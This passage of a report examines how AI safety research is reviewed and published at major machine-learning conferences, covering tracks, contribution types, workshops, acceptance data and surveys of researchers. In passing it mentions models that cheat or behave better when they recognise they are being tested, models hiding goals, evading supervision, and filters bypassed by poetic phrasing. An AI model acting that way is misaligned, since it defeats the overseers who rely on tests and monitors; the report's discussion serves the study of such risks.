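| ICML 2026 | Trustworthy machine learning | Reliability, causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy, robustness |
| ICLR 2027 | Societal considerations | Fairness, privacy |
| AAAI 2027 | A special track on AI alignment | None |

Authors may have other options when they submit. ICLR's 2026 submission form, for instance, had an area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations", although "alignment" does not appear in the list for 2027. The NeurIPS call lists 21 topics but not the areas on the submission form, which may be more specific.

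Many safety papers would also fit under another heading. ICLR has a separate area for interpreting what models have learned, and interpretability is the largest safety topic in the 2026 count. At NeurIPS, the hypothetical study of models that cheat when nobody is checking could go under language models, human interaction or socio-technical aspects.

A paper's subject area mainly affects who judges it. FAccT, the conference on fairness and accountability, relies on the areas authors select when it looks for reviewers and area chairs with the right expertise. In 2026 NeurIPS also tried to give each area chair papers from a single subject, and to group senior area chairs the same way. If the cheating study were submitted under "language models", it would probably go to people who can spot a flaw in the experiment but may find the question odd. Submitting it under "socio-technical aspects" might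 send it to people who see why the question matters but know less about how developers train models.

A named area does not reserve places for its papers or change the review criteria, and it doesn't seem necessary for the share of safety papers to grow. NeurIPS listed AI safety as a topic in 2020, when safety papers made up 0.7% of those accepted at the three main conferences. NeurIPS has no such heading in 2026, yet the share had reached 6.1% by 2025.

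### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI's alignment track has its own chairs, keywords and review criteria. In its call for the January 2026 meeting, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to put alignment problems "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

AAAI (2026) published 106 papers from that meeting's alignment track, which fill one of the 48 issues of the proceedings. The main track received nearly 29,000 submissions, according to AAAI (2026), and about 23,000 remained after the organisers removed those that broke the rules. AAAI doesn't appear to have published a submission total for the alignment track, so outsiders can't tell whether it was easier to get into than the main track.

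Some of the 106 papers have little to do with risk, so the track contains less safety research than its size suggests. They include work on writing essays in Chinese, diagnosing melanoma and perceiving colours. Another proposes a "shape-realism alignment metric" for three-dimensional models. "Alignment" can mean almost any good match between two things, which may explain why that paper is there.

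The track did accept some kinds of work that are scarce elsewhere. Two papers concern governance, one on detecting developers who split up their computing to avoid oversight and one on reporting incidents. Others test whether models can deceive, or study why people make mistakes when they supervise AI. But the two governance papers are only 1.9% of the 106, compared with 1.1% of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These numbers are too small to show that the track is more likely to accept such work.

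For 2027, AAAI expanded the track's keywords from 12 to 22. The new ones include control and monitoring, prompt injection (hiding instructions in material a model reads) and the validity of evaluations. "Recursive self-improvement" replaced "superintelligence". AAAI now also asks how people would notice if their oversight of AI systems doing safety research was failing. More precise keywords should make it easier to find suitable reviewers, if enough have volunteered.

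Authors take a small risk by choosing this track. Its reviewers judge papers on their relevance to alignment and their engagement with the alignment literature. AAAI does not transfer papers between this track and the main one, so a good paper that the reviewers consider off-topic cannot be accepted at AAAI that year. Judging by the paper on three-dimensional shapes, though, reviewers applied the relevance test generously.

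### Work with little to benchmark

Reviewers can easily compare a paper with earlier work if it reports a better score on a standard test. Some useful safety research has no such score. A threat model, for example, describes who or what could cause a harm and by which steps. Other papers show that a safeguard fails, or that a single model can be made to behave in a worrying way under artificial conditions.

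The NeurIPS scoring scale favours papers with plenty of evidence. Reviewers should give the top score only for "exceptionally strong evaluation", and NeurIPS uses "limited evaluation" as its example of a reason to reject a technically solid paper. The detailed criteria are more flexible, telling reviewers to credit new problem framings and new insights into existing methods. NeurIPS also reminds area chairs that new approaches can't match the best results at first, and that some papers don't need extensive experiments.

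In 2026 NeurIPS asked main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types and illustrated the types with well-known papers (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers use the same form for all five but interpret the criteria differently. Nobody can change the type after submission. The last column of this table gives hypothetical safety papers that might suit each type.

| Contribution type | What NeurIPS expects | Possible safety paper |
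|---|---|---|
| General | Sound, original work with well-supported claims | A training method that makes models more honest |
| Theory | Correct proofs, with experiments optional | A proof of when a weak system can supervise a stronger one |
| Use-inspired | A real need among users outside the NeurIPS community | A monitor for a hospital's AI system |
| Concept and feasibility | A highly novel idea too large to validate in one paper | A first demonstration of a new kind of misbehaviour |
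| Negative results | A surprising failure, with a deeper analysis of it | Evidence that a trusted safeguard does not work |

NeurIPS warns that the bar for significance and originality is high for both "concept and feasibility" and "negative results".

#### Negative results

A negative-results paper has to contradict something many people believe. NeurIPS gives the example of a proof that a linear classifier can't separate classes divided by a curved boundary. The proof is rigorous, clear and important, but reviewers should still reject it because readers already know the result or wouldn't be surprised by it.

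Judging papers by how much they surprise reviewers is awkward for safety research. Suppose a team finds that a widely used chatbot filter fails when people phrase their requests as poetry. If most researchers already expect filters to fail, the result won't surprise them, even if many companies rely on the filter. The reviewers who know the subject best may be the least surprised. Reassuring results may instead fail to surprise skeptics. If the cheating study found that models behave just as well when nobody is checking, safety researchers would want to know, but a reviewer who had always thought the worry far-fetched would learn nothing new.

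The guidance also helps safety papers by not requiring authors to offer a fix, so a reviewer shouldn't reject a paper on a broken safeguard because it doesn't propose a better one. One of the guidance's two model papers is a 2017 proof that a risk score can't satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, so NeurIPS accepts that a negative result about harm can be important. Authors do have to explain the failure through proofs or careful experiments, not just report it. That seems reasonable, since a test can fail because of a programming mistake.

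#### Small demonstrations

"Concept and feasibility" is the most promising type for a small demonstration. One of NeurIPS's examples is the 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new design for neural networks. The paper reports tests mainly on small images of handwritten digits, without covering everything the design could do. A safety team could similarly show that one small model learns to hide a goal, and leave larger models to later work.

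The team would still need strong support for its claims. NeurIPS contrasts these papers with workshop papers, whose ideas may be "only partially supported or in progress". Reviewers must also believe that the idea could change how researchers approach an important class of problems or understand machine learning. A reviewer who doubts that models will ever have hidden goals is unlikely to believe this. The example papers are also a little misleading as guides, because NeurIPS chose them years later, when it was already clear how much attention they had received.

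#### Threat models

A purely verbal threat model fits none of the five types well. If its authors can express it mathematically, they could submit it as theory, where NeurIPS values new abstractions that give researchers a vocabulary for "emerging technologies and problems". A threat model about a future risk is unlikely to qualify as "use-inspired", which requires an existing need. ICML requires authors to support their claims with reproducible experiments, sound theoretical analysis or both, which also excludes most informal arguments. AAAI's alignment track accepts "a new perspective/analysis" as a form of novelty, but its reviewers ask whether the authors have evaluated their approach sufficiently.

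#### Evaluations

Researchers who study how to test models can submit to the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, which has its own reviewing guidelines. NeurIPS gives the example of a 2025 paper that found problems with tests of medical AI. The paper could count as use-inspired or as a negative result, but NeurIPS would put it in this track because it is mainly about evaluation. Research showing that models recognise safety tests, and behave better during them, would probably belong there too. The track is useful to safety researchers because they can contribute a better measurement without having to improve a model.

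### Papers that attack AI systems

Conferences accept many papers that expose weaknesses in AI systems. Red-teaming and adversarial robustness account for a quarter of the safety papers in the 2026 count. At least 11 of the 106 titles in AAAI's alignment track describe attacks, such as those on chatbot safeguards, object detectors or watermarks.

Ethics rules still make these papers harder to write. The NeurIPS rule on following the owner's disclosure procedures works well for a chatbot that one company runs, because the company can fix it before the paper appears. But if thousands of people have downloaded a model, the rule works badly because the developer can't fix their copies. For an attack that works on every major chatbot, researchers may have to follow different procedures for a dozen owners.

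NeurIPS asks that every submission include enough information for others to reproduce the results, and reviewers consider this when they score clarity. In attack papers, this conflicts with NeurIPS's request to guard against misuse, because the exact prompts that make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon are the most dangerous part of the paper. Authors can describe the method in general terms and give the prompts only to researchers who accept conditions on their use. A sensible reviewer would accept this, though a strict one could mark the paper down.

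A reviewer can flag such a paper under "safety and security". NeurIPS tells reviewers who flag a paper not to also lower its score before the ethics review, so a suspicion shouldn't count against the paper twice. This rule doesn't apply if the reviewer considers the problem clear enough to skip the ethics review.

NeurIPS's published counts for 2021 to 2023 don't show whether reviewers flag attack papers more often than others, because they group flags by the type of concern, not the type of paper. A privacy flag, for example, might concern a carelessly collected dataset or an attack that extracts personal data from a model. The lower acceptance rate of flagged papers in 2021 doesn't show this either, since it covers all subjects and has other likely causes. NeurIPS could find out by comparing the flags on attack papers with those on papers that propose defences, but outsiders can't because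 the conference keeps flags confidential.

### Position papers

A position paper is the obvious choice for a threat model, a proposal for regulation or an argument that researchers are neglecting a risk. NeurIPS ran its first position-paper track in 2025. According to NeurIPS (2025), the track received nearly 700 submissions and accepted 40 of the 496 that remained after withdrawals and initial checks (about 8%). At the main track's acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 122.

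The chairs accepted few papers so that they could give each one more attention, with new forms of presentation and help in reaching the public. They rejected some papers with high scores. They also rejected some "excellent papers with high technical merit", partly because these required specialised knowledge that might limit discussion. That reasoning favours broad arguments about AI risk over narrow ones. For example, nearly everyone at the conference would be interested in a paper on whether society should slow AI development, while a paper on a flaw in a particular scheme for supervising models might interest only the fifty or so people who badly need to read it.

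Authors did not get the usual chance to reply to reviewers. They completed a survey, which the chairs read before making decisions. The chairs needed many emergency reviewers and finished so late that they advised authors to prepare their papers for other conferences. The chairs recommended accepting a higher share of papers in future.

In 2026 the track received 969 submissions. It required people to write the papers themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. The chairs used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check whether submissions followed this rule. NeurIPS (2026) announced that the chairs would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. The chairs asked for proof that another 123 had followed the rule. If none of the 123 could provide it, the track would lose 31% of its submissions in total.

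Pangram divides a paper into passages and scores it by the share of passages that appear to contain AI-written text. The chairs rejected 77 papers for scoring at least 90%. They rejected 79 more with scores of at least 80% and a further reason for suspicion, such as another rejected paper by the same author. The other 22 rejected papers scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or hadn't said whether they used it.

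The chairs were probably right about most of these papers. Audits had found that Pangram wrongly flags fewer than one human-written paper in a thousand, which would be less than one of the 969. The evidence on permitted uses is weaker, because the chairs tested proofreading, translation and heavy editing on passages from only ten papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages, but ten papers are too few to rule out mistakes on, say, a paper written in Chinese and translated by software.

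ICML also accepts position papers and handles them separately from the main track. NeurIPS's account of its 2025 position-paper track doesn't divide the 40 accepted papers by subject, so finding out how many concern AI risk would require reading the abstracts. The three position papers NeurIPS offered as good examples in 2026 are about Bayesian methods, the quality of tests for graph learning, and causal inference. An author could reasonably conclude that the track is mainly for arguments about research methods, although its rules don't exclude arguments about risk.

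### Workshops

Workshops are the older route for safety papers. In 2019, the first year that ICLR hosted workshops on particular topics, Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues organised one called Safe ML to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna (2019) reported about 100 attendees in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*.

The workshop accepted 35 papers. Five were on long-term safety or value alignment, and 14 were on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. This balance reflected the submissions rather than the organisers' aims, as half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples.

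By the 2026 count, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted only nine safety papers in the same year, compared with these five. One of the five proposed a market in which AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from private firms that the government oversees. That paper would have been hard to place in a main track. Another showed that a learning system can have an incentive to change its task. For example, a household robot that has to predict when its owner wants coffee might wake the owner early to make the prediction easier.

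By 2026 there were far more workshops, and getting one accepted had become competitive. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops* (Neu and Paquette, 2026) gives the figures for ICML.

| | NeurIPS 2026 | ICML 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals considered | 454 | 247 |
| Workshops accepted | 102 (22.5%) | 44 (17.8%) |
| "Safety" in the title | 2 | 2 |
| Also counting alignment, AI governance and language-model security | 4 | 4 |

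About 9% of ICML workshops have safety-related titles, compared with 4% at NeurIPS, but with only four such workshops at each, the difference could easily be chance. Including workshops on trustworthiness, reliability and interpretability would at least double both counts, but many of those are about making products dependable or using AI for science. Counting by title can also miss safety work, since a workshop on AI agents may spend half its day on how they fail.

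Workshop organisers have to compete for a place every time. At NeurIPS, 353 reviewers assessed the proposals, with at least two for each, and the chairs then tried to balance research areas. At ICML, the two workshop chairs, Neu and Paquette, made every decision themselves. They cut the list to about 70 proposals, compared those on similar topics side by side, and admit that the final choices reflected their "personal taste as scientists". A good safety workshop could therefore be rejected because the chairs preferred another one on the same subject. A fashionable topic helps. More than a quarter of all workshops will be about something other than agents, but at least 60 ICML proposals had some version of "agentic AI" in their titles, and a workshop on the safety and security of agents won a place at both conferences.

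The main advantage of a workshop is that authors can present unfinished work to people who care about it and submit a better version elsewhere later. *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI*, an ICLR 2026 workshop that covered the safety of agents, reviewed papers without revealing names and made them non-archival. But employers value non-archival papers less, so a workshop suits a doctoral student better at the start of a project than at the end.

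### Acceptance rates by area

Testing for bias against safety papers requires acceptance rates by subject, and public NeurIPS data are nearly useless for calculating them. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* covers 5,275 accepted papers but only 251 rejected ones, because most authors keep their rejected papers private. More than 16,000 rejected or withdrawn submissions are missing, and authors who make a rejection public are probably not typical.

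ICLR keeps every submission public, including rejected and withdrawn ones. The 2026 data include each paper's area and its reviewers' scores, so anyone could calculate the acceptance rate for each area.

That would not give the rate for safety alone, because ICLR's area combines safety with fairness, privacy and other societal questions. One 2026 submission in the area, for example, is about training a model across many devices without sharing their users' data. It would be better to classify the rejected papers too, using the same language model that classified the accepted ones for the 2026 count.

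If 8% of ICLR's 2026 submissions were about safety, there were about 1,560 safety submissions. The difference between their acceptance rate and that of other submissions would have a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points. One year of data would therefore be enough to reliably detect a true gap of a little over three points, if the classifier worked well.

Review scores would help show whether a gap in acceptance rates was due only to the papers' quality. If area chairs accepted safety papers less often than other papers with the same scores, the reviewers' opinion of their quality couldn't explain the gap. But this comparison wouldn't show whether reviewers had scored safety papers unfairly low.

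### A separate conference for safety

AI safety has no conference equivalent to FAccT or AIES. The closest is probably the Technical AI Safety Conference, which held its third meeting in Oxford in May 2026. AI Safety Tracker's *Upcoming AI safety events* describes it as a free, one-day workshop that welcomes people without research experience.

A full safety conference could set its own criteria. Reviewers could judge a threat model by whether its steps are plausible, and a negative result by how many people rely on what failed, even if specialists had expected the failure. People who understand governance would read the governance papers. Organisers wouldn't have to win a workshop slot each year, and authors would get a permanent publication. There is also enough material now. ICLR and ICML received perhaps 3,700 safety submissions in 2026, though some were probably the same papers submitted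 twice.

The main argument against a separate safety conference is that the people who build advanced AI probably wouldn't attend. They go to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, where a researcher who happens to see a poster on deceptive models might change how she trains her own. Safety researchers would also lose criticism from people who don't share their assumptions, and a small group that reviews its own work can easily start accepting weak experiments because it likes the conclusions.

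Prestige is a practical obstacle to starting a new conference. Employers know what a NeurIPS paper is worth, so a student would send her best work there and her second-best to the new conference, whose reputation would suffer. The new conference would also need many reviewers. NeurIPS had about one reviewer for every submission in 2025. At the same ratio, a conference with 3,700 submissions would need about 3,700 reviewers, many of whom already review for the other major conferences.

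The history of fairness research suggests that a separate venue needn't draw a field's papers away from the main conferences. Stanford HAI found that responsible AI kept a steady share of papers at the general conferences from 2019 to 2025, while FAccT and AIES were also running. However, Roytburg and Miller found that safety and ethics specialists mostly work within their own fields, and another specialised conference might deepen that divide.

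A separate conference would probably do little for interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, which already do well at the main conferences. There is a stronger case for a small archival venue covering threat models, governance and early work on controlling misaligned systems, which the usual review criteria fit badly. AAAI's special track is an easier way to try this, since it has its own reviewers and criteria but is part of a general conference. If AAAI published the track's submission and acceptance figures, it would be much easier to judge whether the approach is working.

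## Arguments over how much attention AI risk should get

In 2026, 8.3% of the papers that ICLR and ICML accepted were about AI safety. People who disagree about whether that is enough often use different standards.

| What "enough" could mean | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| As much as researchers themselves want | Surveys of conference authors |
| As much as the size of the risk justifies | Estimates of how likely and how bad the harms are, and of how far more research would reduce them |
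| As much as good safety papers would win in fair competition | Acceptance rates for safety papers and for other papers of similar quality |

If few people write about AI risk, a conference could review every safety paper fairly and still accept far fewer than the danger warrants. Nobody appears to have published the acceptance rates needed to test whether reviews are fair, although they could be calculated from ICLR's public data. There is much more evidence on what researchers want.

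### What researchers want

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed machine-learning authors several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The researchers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, another general AI conference or a leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%.

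A random subset of 1,329 respondents answered the question "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", compared with "how much it is currently prioritized", and 70% chose "more" or "much more". The later journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), gives the share as 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the rise between those years is too large to be chance, though the later rise to 70% could easily be chance.

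Most of the change may have come early. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68% of NeurIPS and ICML authors surveyed in 2019 already wanted AI safety prioritised more. That survey defined safety more broadly, to include making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and the researchers who ran it warn that the definition may explain some of the increase.

It is also easy to read too much into the 70% figure. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities. Their examples included policy research on maximising AI's public benefits, which falls outside AI safety as this report defines it. Some respondents saw an extra example about bias, which did not significantly change their answers. The question was about society's priorities, so a respondent could want more government funding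 for safety without wanting NeurIPS to accept more papers on it.

Respondents could also say they wanted more of something without having to give anything up. In another part of the survey, which came closer to posing a trade-off, they read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. Of those who answered, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

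The answers also date from October 2023. Safety's share of accepted papers has since grown more than fivefold, so some of the researchers who wanted more safety research may now be satisfied. AI Impacts has released a 2024 round of the survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but it too predates most of the growth.

AI researchers' support for slowing AI development may have grown since 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity and 38% preferred faster progress. The results are only loosely comparable because the 2023 question covered all AI progress. Researchers who want companies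 to slow down also may not want more conference papers about risk.

### Who chooses to answer

Since 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey did not respond, the result could be badly wrong if researchers worried about AI were much more willing to take part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety probably were more willing. To limit this bias, the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

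There also seem to have been few such people, since only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Even if all of that group wanted more safety research, about two-thirds of the other respondents would have wanted it too.

Authors who wanted safety prioritised more may also have been more likely to respond, which would have inflated the 70% figure. If only half of all authors held that view, they would have to have been 2.3 times as likely to respond as the rest to produce that figure. The differences that AI Impacts could measure were smaller. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), women took part at 66% of the average rate, people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates at 84%, and authors with over 1,000 citations at 69%. If authors who wanted more safety research were 1.5 times as likely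 to respond, the true figure would be 61%. A majority probably did want more, though perhaps a smaller one than reported.

Critics object more to the survey questions. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk (human extinction or something comparably permanent). They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain and varied their views are. AI Impacts' funders include Open Philanthropy, which also funds a lot of safety research.

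A mid-2024 survey of people who had posted AI papers online, with 4,260 responses analysed, asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 10% other misuse, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs.

O'Donovan and colleagues had a larger sample than AI Impacts did in 2023, but a lower response rate. They give their rate as 7.6%, while AI Impacts gives it as 4%. Both figures can be right, depending on which responses are counted. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%), and the team used 4,260 responses (4.3%). About 14% of the people AI Impacts contacted finished its 2023 survey.

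The 3% figure for existential risk is weaker evidence against the AI safety field's focus on speculative risks than O'Donovan and colleagues suggest. They coded "alignment and control" (4%), "advanced AI" (2%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1%) separately from existential risk. Together the five categories cover up to 12% of answers, more than any single worry on the list. Some of the malicious use that people had in mind would also count as a safety problem. Bias, at 4.5%, was hardly more common than existential risk.

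The two surveys are consistent, because a researcher can worry most about fake news and still think society spends too little on preventing worse harms.

### The argument from severity and neglect

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the best-known case for giving AI risk more attention, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a poll that summer 70% of American voters agreed with the statement, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

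Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, puts the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews held in 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and AI companies. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

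The argument for giving AI risk more attention has three steps. First, a small chance of an enormous loss is itself a large expected loss. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is equivalent to 400 million expected deaths. Second, few people work on the problem, so an additional researcher should achieve more there than in a crowded field. Third, research can reduce the risk.

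A simple model helps to show what these steps imply about conferences. Suppose that each doubling of the research in a field is worth the same as the last. If *s* is safety's share of papers, the total value is

*a* log *s* + *b* log(1 − *s*)

where *a* and *b* measure the value of doubling safety research and all other machine-learning research. This is greatest when *s* = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). A share of 8.3% would therefore be right only if doubling safety research were worth about one-eleventh as much as doubling everything else in machine learning.

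One-eleventh will seem far too low to anyone who accepts a 5% chance of extinction and thinks research could remove much of it, and too high to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary. The model is crude, since it treats all papers as equally useful and leaves out research outside conferences, but it does clarify what people are disagreeing about.

The probability estimates are unreliable and depend heavily on who is asked and how. The journal version of the survey cites a 2022 study in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Answers from members of the public differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is one of several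 criticisms of the 5% figure.

A lower probability doesn't defeat the argument, because even 0.38% amounts to 30 million expected deaths. The weaker step is the claim that research can reduce the risk, for which there are hardly any numbers. In the 2023 survey, 57% of respondents thought Russell's problem was harder than other problems in AI, which could be a reason to start early or to expect little progress.

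The value of another safety paper must also depend on its subject. In an *Expert Survey* listed by ICML, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of safety and security research by importance and by how much progress seemed possible. They favoured early warning and monitoring in general, and some of their highest-rated areas were tests for dangerous capabilities and better oversight of AI agents. Yet tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring make up less than 5% of the safety papers in the 2026 count.

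Interpretability makes up 28%, and some people object to that. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with *Dan Braun's Shortform* (Braun, 2026), a commenter called Buck wrote that work on the inner mechanisms of models had probably been "pretty bad" for AI safety, because the people who did it could have been doing something else. Braun complained that jobs and funding reward unambitious projects. If either is right, the conferences could double the share of safety research without achieving much.

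### Quality, capabilities and doubt

One reply is that conferences select papers for quality, not for how much society needs them. If the program chairs of ICLR and ICML had doubled safety's share of accepted papers in 2026 without accepting more papers overall, they would have had to accept 54% of safety submissions instead of 27%, based on the rough estimate of 3,700 such submissions. Reviewers would have considered many of the extra papers too weak, and safety research would soon have gained a reputation for low standards.

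The principle that papers should be accepted on quality is a good argument against quotas for AI risk papers, but it doesn't show that their present share is right. Reviewers can only choose from what people submit. They also score papers for significance, so their judgments of quality partly reflect their views about which problems matter. Funders and doctoral supervisors are better placed than program chairs to change the share, because they influence what people work on.

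Another reply is that safety techniques can make systems more capable. The obvious example is alignment training, the subject of a fifth of the safety papers. A model that reliably does what people ask is safer in some ways, but it is also more useful, so companies will sell it more widely and have more money to develop the next one. If this effect is large enough, safety research could leave the world worse off.

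Grace and colleagues allowed for this objection by defining safety research to count only reductions in risk beyond those that come from making systems more capable. Authors could apply the same test by comparing their model with an equally capable one trained in another way. The objection applies much less to research on monitoring, since a program that checks a model for sabotage does not make that model more capable. It seems to support changing the mix of safety papers more than reducing their number.

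Researchers also disagree about which risks are real. In a 2022 survey of language researchers, conducted before ChatGPT was released, 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In the 2025 interviews about automated AI research, academics were more sceptical than company researchers that progress would become explosive. Company researchers see more of the newest systems, but their careers, and often the value of their shares, depend on AI being momentous, so it is hard to know whose judgement to trust more.

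Beliefs about future systems explain part of the split. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5% of the people who thought human-level general AI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People in that second group were more likely to name hype (10% compared with 2%).

Opinion surveys can show where experts differ on how much attention AI risk should get, but more of them won't settle the question. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had 272 experts rank AI risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. But experts who read the same arguments can converge on the same mistake. Experiments on whether models deceive their developers, or get better at evading supervision as they grow more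 capable, would be more informative. Some people oppose safety research because the risks are unproven, but that argument is weakened by the fact that the research is how people would find out whether the risks are real.

### Present harms and extreme risks

Researchers who put present harms first often see attention to extinction risk as a distraction. O'Donovan and colleagues write that AI safety has "prioritised existential, long-term and speculative risks" at the expense of harms that are "more immediate and unequally distributed". They want researchers and policymakers to work on social problems that already concern people, "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

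The second complaint, about unequal distribution, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Extinction would affect everybody, so a person who thinks only about extinction can ignore the question of who gets hurt. A biased hiring program hurts particular people, who may have little say in how companies build it. In the same survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry. At conferences where most authors are men, harms that mainly affect other people may get too little attention even if nobody intends it.

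On the other side, the signatories of the 2023 statement put extinction in the same class as nuclear war. Their strongest point is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people can correct a discriminatory program, though too late for those it has already harmed. Waiting until a harm is immediate makes sense only if there will be time to respond. The weakness of this reasoning is that it could justify giving a large share of attention to almost any danger, however fanciful, if the imagined loss is big enough. Its supporters therefore still have to show that the probability isn't negligible.

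Agreeing with the statement doesn't require neglecting discrimination, and the subject need not compete with AI risk for space at conferences that are growing so quickly. The two are more likely to compete for grants and regulators' attention, which may not have grown as fast.

Some researchers want the two groups to work together. Roytburg and Miller argue for shared benchmarks and shared venues. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) goes further and treats "AI safety and ethics" as one field. The study surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17, from technical, social, governance and philosophical backgrounds. It asked about research on human subjects and had respondents judge other methods against four risk scenarios that varied in severity and imminence.

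Looking for methods that work on both kinds of risk seems more promising than trying to get everyone to agree on which is worse. For example, a method for detecting when a model hides the real reason for a decision might expose both a model that rejects job applicants because of their race and one that deliberately fails a safety test. Researchers could collaborate on it even if they disagreed completely about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues also call for collaboration, but only on the harms they already put first, which is unlikely to attract the other side.

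### Old work under new names

A sceptic could accept all the counts and still argue that attention to risk has barely grown, because authors have started to call the work they already did "safety". The survey of 105 research areas shows how labels can change. The version that ICML lists uses "AI Safety & Security", while another version, also titled *Expert Survey* (2025), uses "AI Reliability & Security" for the same list of topics. A paper on robustness could presumably be relabelled in the same way.

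Stanford HAI's figures give this objection some support. Its broad "security and safety" category grew about fourfold from 2019 to 2025. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS together accepted about 4.5 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019, so by this measure safety and security did not grow faster than the conferences. Only the 2026 count, which uses a narrower definition, shows a steep rise.

If relabelling explained the whole rise, about 8% of the papers from 2019, or roughly 225, would have to be safety research that was not labelled as such. The language model used for the count identified nine. It classified papers by their abstracts, so authors could have influenced the result by adding a sentence about misaligned AI. But the abstracts also described the methods, and the model seems unlikely to have missed more than 200 papers just because they lacked a fashionable term.

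Much of the difference is probably a real change of subject within the same broad area. In 2019 a researcher studying attacks on AI would typically have altered a photograph until a program mistook a panda for a gibbon. The same researcher might now try to persuade a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. Papers on either topic can be classed as "security" using a keyword list, but only the second topic involves a dangerous use of a capable system.

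A blind test could show how much of the apparent growth in AI safety research is relabelling. Researchers would take a few hundred abstracts from 2019 and 2026, remove the introductory claims and words such as "safety" and "alignment", and ask readers who don't know the dates to classify what each team did. If the gap in safety work between the two years shrank sharply, sceptics who attribute the growth to relabelling would be largely right.

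### Publication outside conferences

The conferences' share also matters less if important safety findings appear elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one of the most prominent safety publications of that year, did not go through a conference. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provided its secretariat.

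Specialists checked the work. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update from the previous October, describes an advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel is far broader than the handful of reviewers who read a NeurIPS paper, but it gives "technical feedback only", and the chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. At a conference, program chairs who had no part in writing a paper can refuse to publish it.

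The report synthesizes existing research, so its quality depends on the studies it draws on. Conferences such as ICLR still do much of the checking of such studies, so a government that relies on such a report also depends indirectly on conference reviewers.

Review can also come too late to affect how people receive a result. Grace and colleagues posted their survey in January 2024, and newspapers reported the 5% figure within days. The peer-reviewed journal version appeared in October 2025, long after the public argument about the figure had ended.

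Conferences may become even less important to AI risk research as companies keep their best systems to themselves. In the interviews about automated AI research, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. University researchers couldn't test those models, so the most important evidence about them would have to come from their developers or from a government institute with special access.

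That makes outside review harder to get but more valuable. A company has a commercial interest in finding that its model is safe, and its staff choose which tests to publish. If it submitted the work to a conference, anonymous reviewers could point out if the experiments didn't support the conclusion, although they couldn't repeat the experiments without access to the model.
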